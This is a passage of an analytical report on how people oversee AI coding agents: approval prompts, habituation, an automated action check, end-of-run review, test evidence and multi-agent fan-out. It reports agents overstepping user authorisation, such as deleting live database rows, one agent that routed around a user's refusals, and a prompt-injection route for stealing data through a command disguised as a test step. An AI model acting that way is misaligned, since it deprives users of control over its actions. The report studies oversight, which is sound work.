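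A standing permission can cover more than the user had in mind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, warns that "always allow" choices silently extend what the agent may do. Someone who allows Python to let the agent test a billing function has also allowed any later script, including one that rewrites customers' records.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompts did not tell them enough to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they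 can't show how often broad permissions cause damage.

### Approval rates when most requests are safe

In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. Users could approve prompts at these rates even if they read each one carefully.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and a careful user reads them all and refuses 30. Someone who refuses 30 at random has the same 97% approval rate, but on average catches only about one of the requests the careful user refused. To distinguish these users, we have to know which requests they refused.

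The comparison with plans doesn't settle the matter either. Even someone who read plans and permission prompts with equal care would probably reject more of the plans, because a plan contains many choices and the user may prefer a different design. A plan also tends to come at the start of a task, when the user is still present and thinking about it.

People may also read selectively. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. However, 76.6% said they check more closely when a request involves writing or deleting something or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. When attention is limited, it makes sense to glance at a request to read a file and study a request to delete one.

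These answers are self-reported, and people rarely like to admit carelessness. Even so, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

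The testers refused only 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers' behaviour is typical, adding a human approver to the automated check would increase the share of these commands blocked by less than one percentage point.

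The testers' behavior probably isn't typical of developers who work on their own systems. The testers had no stake in the code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. Several practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed also paid less attention in a controlled environment. But the testers knew that someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful.

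Anthropic published the results in the same article that announced the automated check as the new default, so it had an interest in showing a large gap. The article also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so we can't tell whether they approved dangerous requests because they didn't recognise the danger or because they were reluctant to refuse. A check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Separate evidence suggests that Anthropic's check doesn't do this, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees.

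About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the command would appear or how many testers reached 50 prompts. Those who did may have been clicking through prompts quickly from the start.

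The decline also follows the number of prompts, and fifty prompts could arrive in 20 minutes or over a whole day. An agent that works for an hour without asking sends its user fewer prompts than one that asks every minute, so longer turns could lead people to read each request more carefully. But someone who returns from other work to answer a prompt must also remember what the agent was doing, and Anthropic did not report testing that situation.

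### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It depends on how often people have seen something, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long they have been watching. According to one theory, the brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears, and when a later warning matches that model, people respond to the model and pay less attention to what is on the screen.

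Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 students who installed and rated apps on their own phones for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, the students saw a list of permissions the app requested. The researchers told them to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and made them pass a quiz on them. The students saw about five of these warnings a day, and roughly a third included a risky permission.

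Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example with animations, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without warnings, but this didn't make up for the overall decline.

People can also miss a change in the wording of a familiar message. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, only 14% of participants immediately noticed that the content of a repeated message had changed. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, who ran that experiment, followed it up in 2014 with *Harder to Ignore?*, which found that more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Repetition had no such effect when people had to interact with the changed text before they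 could dismiss the message.

Habituation carries over to warnings that people have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman. Some had to dismiss a routine notification after each of the first 14 pictures before they saw a security warning. They paid less attention to the warning and followed it less often than people who saw it at the start, especially when it resembled the notifications. To rule out fatigue, the researchers showed other participants a picture of a duck instead of a warning. This matters for agents because a dangerous command usually appears in the same kind of approval prompt as hundreds of harmless ones.

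Habituation during the session could explain why Anthropic's testers went from catching 17% of the dangerous commands to catching 5%, but it is less clear why they caught so few early on. They may have arrived with the habit of approving prompts, or formed it very quickly. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. The danger was also harder for the testers to recognise than for the students, who had learned exactly which four permissions to refuse.

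Some evidence suggests that people become more lenient towards agents over months as well. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly assessed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects did not rise.

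The researchers favour habituation as the explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how specific or useful the comments were. Reviewers who approved everything by reflex would be unlikely to keep writing such comments, though they may have written them on only a few submissions.

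### Independent experiments with agent prompts

Two independent experiments also measured how often people stop an agent's unwanted actions, and both found much better performance than Anthropic did.

| | People answering ordinary prompts | Unwanted requests | Share they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
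| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The frequency of unwanted requests may explain much of the difference, because participants who saw an improper request every few minutes had good reason to stay suspicious. They also had only 12 or 18 decisions to make. Anthropic's experiment is closer to real use in both respects, but the kinds of request also differed, so the results don't show how much each factor matters.

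*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a careful reader can lack the information to refuse a request. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the raw invoices.

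Participants with an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those shown the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions approved 32.5%, but their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. At those speeds, 100 prompts would take about 64 minutes instead of 27, which few people would accept in a working day. Arranging the same facts around the action's consequences reduced unsafe approvals to 24.2%, although the difference from the full-log group could be due to chance.

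In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. Not every approval of these actions was a lapse in attention. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

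Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The comparison isn't fully random, because Yan recruited some of this group later and they saw only the actions their rules left for them to decide. It is still evidence that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people read them properly.

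In a third group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, which were the ones that needed a decision, but participants still approved 46% of the seven.

### The change to automated approval

Anthropic introduced auto mode, its automated check, as an option in March 2026. On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default the following week. Enterprise administrators would receive notice before the change applied to their organizations.

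In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. An AI model checks other actions, such as shell commands, unless a narrow allow-rule covers them. Very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, don't apply in this mode. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks only the actions the first flagged.

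When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. With manual prompts, a refusal sometimes restricts the agent less than the user intended. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits.

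According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of the growth in turn length may therefore come from removing prompts, even if the agent works no faster and the tasks are no larger.

Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

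Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. The agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

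This is useful evidence from real work, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, mostly for minor reasons, the two modes would have the same overall rate of serious harm.

Willison (2026) agrees that automated checking is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He would like more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He argues that a malicious software package could steal data through a command that looks like an ordinary step in running tests. He prefers to run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

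Under the new default, users still set the task, can add rules about what the agent must never do, and have to answer when the check can't resolve a problem. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so an overnight run can still end up waiting for someone who is asleep. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

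The check also looks for dangerous actions, not mistakes in the work. If the agent writes a billing function that ignores refunds, the check doesn't run, because the function is in a project file, where users can inspect and undo changes later. Since nobody approves the individual edits, the user's main chance to notice the missing refunds is when reviewing the finished work.

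## Reviewing finished work after a long run

Someone who supervises only at the end starts at a disadvantage. An early mistake has had the whole run to affect later work. The reviewer didn't see the agent choose between approaches, so they can easily overlook that there was a choice. They often have more to read, and rejecting the work may mean waiting for another run, which takes another night if the job runs overnight.

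### How an early mistake grows

Suppose an agent is rebuilding a billing system and completes one piece a minute, such as a function, a test or a report. Each new piece relies on two earlier ones, picked at random, and is wrong if either of them is. After five minutes, one of the five pieces, the balance function, ignores refunds.

If a share x of the existing pieces is wrong, the next piece is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − x)². On average, the odds that a piece is wrong then grow roughly in proportion to n, the number of pieces:

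x/(1 − x) = n/20

If each wrong piece takes two minutes to correct, the cost of finding the mistake late rises quickly:

| When the user finds the mistake | Pieces built | Wrong pieces | Time to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 60 | 45 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 3 hours | 180 | 162 | 5 hours 24 minutes |

The run is 36 times as long at hour three as at minute five, but the repair takes 162 times as long.

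These figures are invented, and mistakes in real software can be easier to fix. If every invoice and report uses the same balance function, correcting that function corrects them all, but the fix won't change tests that expect the wrong balance or bills that have already gone out. The agent can also do most of the repairs, but the user then has to check the repaired pieces.

After a three-hour run, starting again may be easier because it takes only a few minutes of the user's own time. But it also means waiting another three hours, and someone who needs the system that morning may decide that the existing version is good enough.

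Evidence for reviewing programming work early long predates AI agents. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) uses data from courses in which developers recorded their own defects, and concludes that it is best to review a piece of work before using it in any other activity. But design reviews caught only 53% of the defects developers introduced while designing, leaving the rest for later.

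### The silent-defect experiment

The best evidence on how well people check an agent's finished code comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which included the billing function. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing over the code, and the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

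Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They were usually confident even in the 43 cases where they failed, and most of them had made some effort to check:

| How far the review got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
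| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to correct it | 4 |
| Corrected the fault | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. A typical general check was asking the agent to "check" its code.

Successful reviews took an average of 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8 minutes. The longer time includes correcting the fault, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes would have made the unsuccessful reviews succeed. Participants spent 62% of successful reviews not typing, compared with 43% of unsuccessful ones. They were probably reading and thinking, which a keystroke log would record as inactivity.

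Beginners corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people corrected. Less skilled participants were about as confident as the others, so people who use an agent to produce code they can't evaluate may be no more doubtful about it than skilled programmers would be.

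The overall success rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants corrected 75% of the defects in the billing task, the easiest of the six, but only 8% in the hardest. Missing refunds are therefore a fairly mild example of a silent defect.

After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They corrected 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. In the second round they interpreted what they found more accurately, though they didn't check more often. Some had also begun to expect a trap. Outside an experiment, people rarely receive such feedback, because a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

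A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the rapid decline as suggestive. Across all task orders, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure, at 39% and 40%.

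The researchers did not vary how long the agent worked, so their results can't show whether people review worse after a long wait. Reviewing was in some ways easier than in real work, since participants had one function to examine, could reopen the requirements at any time and hadn't just spent hours doing something else. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

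### What people miss in the record of a run

A reviewer who missed the run can still read its trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how much this helps, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

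The researchers first had people run three tasks at once. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the basket instead of two, and the participant believed it.

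The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A reviewer who arrived later would have had to find the assumption in a long, repetitive trace. Eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran, largely because it was slow. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back".

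The researchers then showed people finished runs with three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the checklist, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

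Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, such as opening the aquarium's website and looking up each price, and still copy the wrong number.

For the last study, the researchers built a display that linked the checklist to the full trace and put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with this display and four with the ordinary trace.

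| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per run | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when the person accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display and became more confident, especially when they were wrong, but their accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the published averages, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display.

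With so few participants, the differences in speed and accuracy could be due to chance, and the evidence for overconfidence is only slightly stronger. The green ticks may have contributed to the overconfidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants also had a soft limit of five minutes per run, and they had not waited for the agent, so the study can't show the effect of latency.

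### Human review as output grows

Programmers have long reviewed each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, so there are extensive records of how they treat agents' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the load on each reviewer had doubled.

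The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of all pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at around half. Among the pull requests that humans reviewed, the share with a comment therefore fell from roughly 44% to 31%. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, but the approval alone isn't evidence that they did.

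He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. It seems more likely that reviewers looked less closely at everything, because there was so much more of it, than that they simply neglected AI-written code. This fits the idea that agents weaken review by producing more work. It is only weak evidence about the effect of waiting, because many short runs can produce as much code as a few long ones.

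Records from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, are harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. But in projects that also had pull requests from people, the figure was 29% for agents and 35% for people. By the paper's count, at least one human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

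In those shared projects, however, about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Telling an agent what to do next is a form of supervision, but the person may not have examined the code first.

Review in public projects may also have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share without review had fallen towards the rate for human code, which held steady at about 14%. Review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied. The increase in public projects also seems to conflict with the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found among repeat reviewers, though more people could be reviewing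 agents' work while each becomes more lenient.

The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that only the developer who had started the agent examined the work in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reader. The comparison between agent and human code reverses depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or an author. The developer's review clearly counts when the question is whether people supervise their own agents, even if a project would prefer a second opinion.

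Results for other measures of effort are mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster and attract more comments than humans' pull requests do, but the differences are negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

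Most agent-written code that projects accept is merged without visible human correction. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests, in which 288 (79%) had neither a round of feedback nor changes from a reviewer. Reviewers gave feedback or made changes on 29 of the 49 Copilot pull requests, but on only one of the 167 from Codex. Good code needs no correction, so these figures don't show whether reviewers checked the code carefully or barely looked at it.

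### The size of the change

Reviewing becomes harder when there is more to read. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article on an older study by a company that sold review software, reports that reviewers found fewer defects per line as changes grew. It recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, at less than 500 lines an hour. Conley, summarising the same study on his blog, adds that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

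The company had a commercial interest in the subject. It also counted only the defects that reviewers found, not the total, so larger changes may have contained fewer defects per line. Still, the reading speeds are a rough guide to how long a thorough review would take. If an overnight run produced 8,000 lines, reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 20 hours, much longer than the agent took to write them.

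A long run can end in a small change, since an agent can spend hours finding a fault that takes one line to correct. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests were typically smaller than human ones. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labeled as AI were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41 for those without the label.

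Pull request size varies even more between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that the median pull request changed 63 lines for Codex, 495 for Claude Code and 52 for people. Claude Code's pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Kraishan suggests that their size explains the wait, but the sample includes only 459 Claude Code pull requests, and the people who used Claude Code may have given it different tasks.

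*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis of public projects in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent had written them. We would expect the opposite if people were reluctant to reject work because they would have to repeat the run. But the people who maintain a public project often didn't start the run and don't have to repeat it. Many rejections also have little to do with code quality, because reviewers abandon a pull request or find that it duplicates another. These records therefore can't show what people do with a large result they have waited all night for.

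### What happens after approval

If reviewers are letting more faults through, some of the faulty changes should later be reversed. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly while human review declined. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The agents may have written sound code, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people would have found. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and failures in use.

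In public projects, agents' pull requests are not consistently reversed more often than people's. Kraishan looked for messages indicating a reversal within 90 days and found them for 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those from Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. The rates for the other agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. Users choose which tasks to give each agent, so a low rate may reflect easier work. The method also misses faulty code that someone rewrote without recording a reversal.

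*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used 88 analyses of 854,139 lines to measure how long agents' code lasts before anyone changes it. Code from agents that developers direct more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 cross-project analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three analyses showed this, which is no more than chance would produce.

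The products and their tasks differ in too many ways to credit human supervision for the durability of Copilot's code. Long survival also doesn't prove that the code is good, because people leave code alone when they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automatic code analysis were still in the latest version.

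### The case for reviewing at the end

Despite these difficulties, waiting until an agent has finished has advantages. Agents correct many of their own mistakes, for example after a failed test. Someone watching live may spend time on mistakes the agent would have fixed anyway, while a later reviewer sees only those that remain. The finished work also no longer changes, so the reviewer can go back to the requirements, compare two files and take a break without missing anything.

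People can also check a finished program by using it. During the run, a user may see only that the agent has edited a balance calculation. Afterwards, they can enter a $40 charge and a $40 refund and see that the balance is wrong, even if they don't understand the code.

Choosing when to review helps only if people use the time well. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers of agents' pull requests for seven months and found that their median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer and shorter comments, averaging 18.6 words per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 13.5 in the last. The pull requests probably spent the extra hours waiting in a queue rather than being read calmly. The delay may also have come from when agents submitted their work, and reviewers may have written less because the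 code had improved.

Review at the end works best when the result is small enough to read, mistakes are easy to undo, and the reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice what might be missing. The aquarium task met the first two conditions, but people still missed errors because they didn't think to ask where each price had come from. More time alone wouldn't have fixed that. On a larger job, the reviewer may ask the right question but find that half the system already depends on the error.

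### When passing tests are good evidence

Most people can't read everything an agent produces over several hours of work, so they rely on tests. This is often sensible, because a computer can run thousands of tests in minutes and repeat them after every change without tiring. But a passing test is evidence against a fault only if the fault would probably have made the test fail.

Suppose that, from experience, a user thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent's billing function ignores refunds. One test enters a charge and a refund. It would catch the fault 95% of the time and would always pass a correct function. If it passes, the chance that the function ignores refunds is:

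(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) = 1.2%

Another test covers only charges and cancellations. It passes whether or not the function handles refunds, so the chance of a fault remains 20%. A thousand more tests of the same kind would leave it at 20%, though a report of 1,001 passed tests looks far more convincing than a report of one.

Some participants in the silent-defect experiment took passing checks as enough to show that their solution was correct. One ran the tests and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". But another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tested that case, and found a fault.

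Tests are most trustworthy when someone wrote them from the requirements before the agent began and they have already failed on a version known to be wrong. They are particularly good at showing that an agent hasn't broken something that used to work, but they are much weaker evidence that it has understood a new request, because the user may have left the same requirement out of both the instruction and the tests.

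Reading the code can find faults that tests don't. Burke's *The Best Ways to Find Bugs in Your Code* summarises figures from the programming textbook *Code Complete* indicating that people find more bugs per hour by inspecting code than by testing it. The two methods may also find different kinds of bugs, so Burke recommends using more than one method. Those figures come from code that people wrote, and agents have made tests much easier to write and run.

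Agents usually write tests for their own code too. If the agent makes a slip, such as writing a plus sign where it meant a minus, the code will fail the test. But the tests don't help if the agent has misunderstood the task. An agent that thinks refunds don't affect the balance may write a test that expects a $40 balance to still be $40 after a full refund. That test will pass with the wrong code and fail once someone corrects it.

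## Supervising several agents at once

A programmer who gives an agent a 20-minute task can easily start a second agent while waiting, and then a third, since none of them needs attention while it works. One agent might be correcting the billing function while another rewrites the invoices and a third updates the monthly reports. All three will return results or questions to the same person. If the billing function is ready while the programmer is halfway through reviewing the invoice code, the programmer has to either leave the function waiting or interrupt the review.

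Most Codex users at OpenAI already run several agents at once at least some of the time. Researchers who wanted one operator to control several robots faced the same problem more than 20 years ago and worked out a formula for how many one person can control.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long an operator can leave it alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. The operator then has to spend some interaction time getting it back on course. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct, follows from these two quantities:

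FO = NT/IT + 1

A robot's cycle consists of neglect time (NT), when it works without the operator, and interaction time (IT), when the operator attends to it. Each cycle lasts NT + IT minutes and occupies the operator for IT of them, so one operator can handle (NT + IT)/IT robots.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each interaction takes five, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The user instructs the first agent from minute 0 to minute 5, the second from minute 5 to minute 10, and so on. The user finishes instructing the fifth at minute 25, just as the first finishes its 20 minutes of work. The user is then busy the whole time, so a sixth agent would have to wait.

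In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a closely related equation in experiments. They divide a robot's activity time (how long it stays active after an instruction) by the interaction time to estimate how many robots one person can operate. They also work backward from the equation to estimate how much attention each interaction takes, which is hard to observe directly because so much of it is thinking. This could be useful for AI agents, because usage logs record activity much better than attention. For example, if each agent stays active for 20 minutes per instruction, someone who keeps ten agents active can spend an average of only two minutes on each instruction.

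In practice, some robots have needed two or three operators each, while one operator has controlled 12 to 16 highly automated robots. The formula works best as a rough guide for designers. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in order and never responds to a false alarm. A coding agent that stops to ask an unnecessary question causes something like a false alarm, because the user has to read the question to learn that it didn't matter.

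### Waiting for the user's attention

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that such predictions must include the time each machine spends waiting for its operator. They studied uncrewed aircraft, for which a long wait can lead to failure. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in course slides that share the paper's title, summarise three sources of waiting. An aircraft waits while the operator works out a solution and carries it out, while the operator deals with other aircraft, and while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation. The interaction time already covers the first of these. The other two, the queue and the delay in awareness, form a new term, WT:

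FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With five minutes of queueing, the earlier example becomes 20/(5 + 5) + 1 = 3 agents instead of five.

More automation can shorten the queue, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) explored this approach. But automation doesn't remove the delay in awareness. Cummings and Mitchell also examined a highly automated system that used management by exception, in which the machine carries on unless the operator objects. Although this should have relieved most of the queueing, delays in awareness still cut the predicted capacity by 36%, which would reduce five agents to about three.

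Queues form even when the user has enough time on average, because agents come back at irregular intervals. The following figures are calculated rather than observed, and assume that runs average 20 minutes, interactions average five minutes, both times are exponentially distributed, and the user handles one agent at a time.

| Agents | Average wait before the user starts on a result | Share of the user's time taken | Results handled per hour |
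|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 minutes | 55% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6.2 minutes | 80% | 9.6 |
| 8 | 16.3 minutes | 97% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 25.3 minutes | 99% | 11.9 |

With five agents, the user is idle a fifth of the time, but results wait more than six minutes on average. Going from five agents to ten raises output by only about a quarter and quadruples the average wait. The user can't handle more than 12 results an hour, however many agents are running, because each result takes five minutes to review.

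Whether the waiting matters depends on the machine. An aircraft without orders burns fuel and may miss its target, so three aircraft could be the right limit. A coding agent that has finished its work can usually sit idle without doing any harm, and five agents still get more done than three. But when a result has waited 25 minutes, the user has done several other jobs in the meantime and takes longer to remember the task. A queue that never empties also puts pressure on the user to hurry each review.

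### Real and estimated neglect time

The formula assumes that the user knows how long an agent can safely work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can actually operate by itself from how long a person estimates it can. The robot's actual ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, but the fan-out people achieve also depends on their estimates. In tests of this model, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

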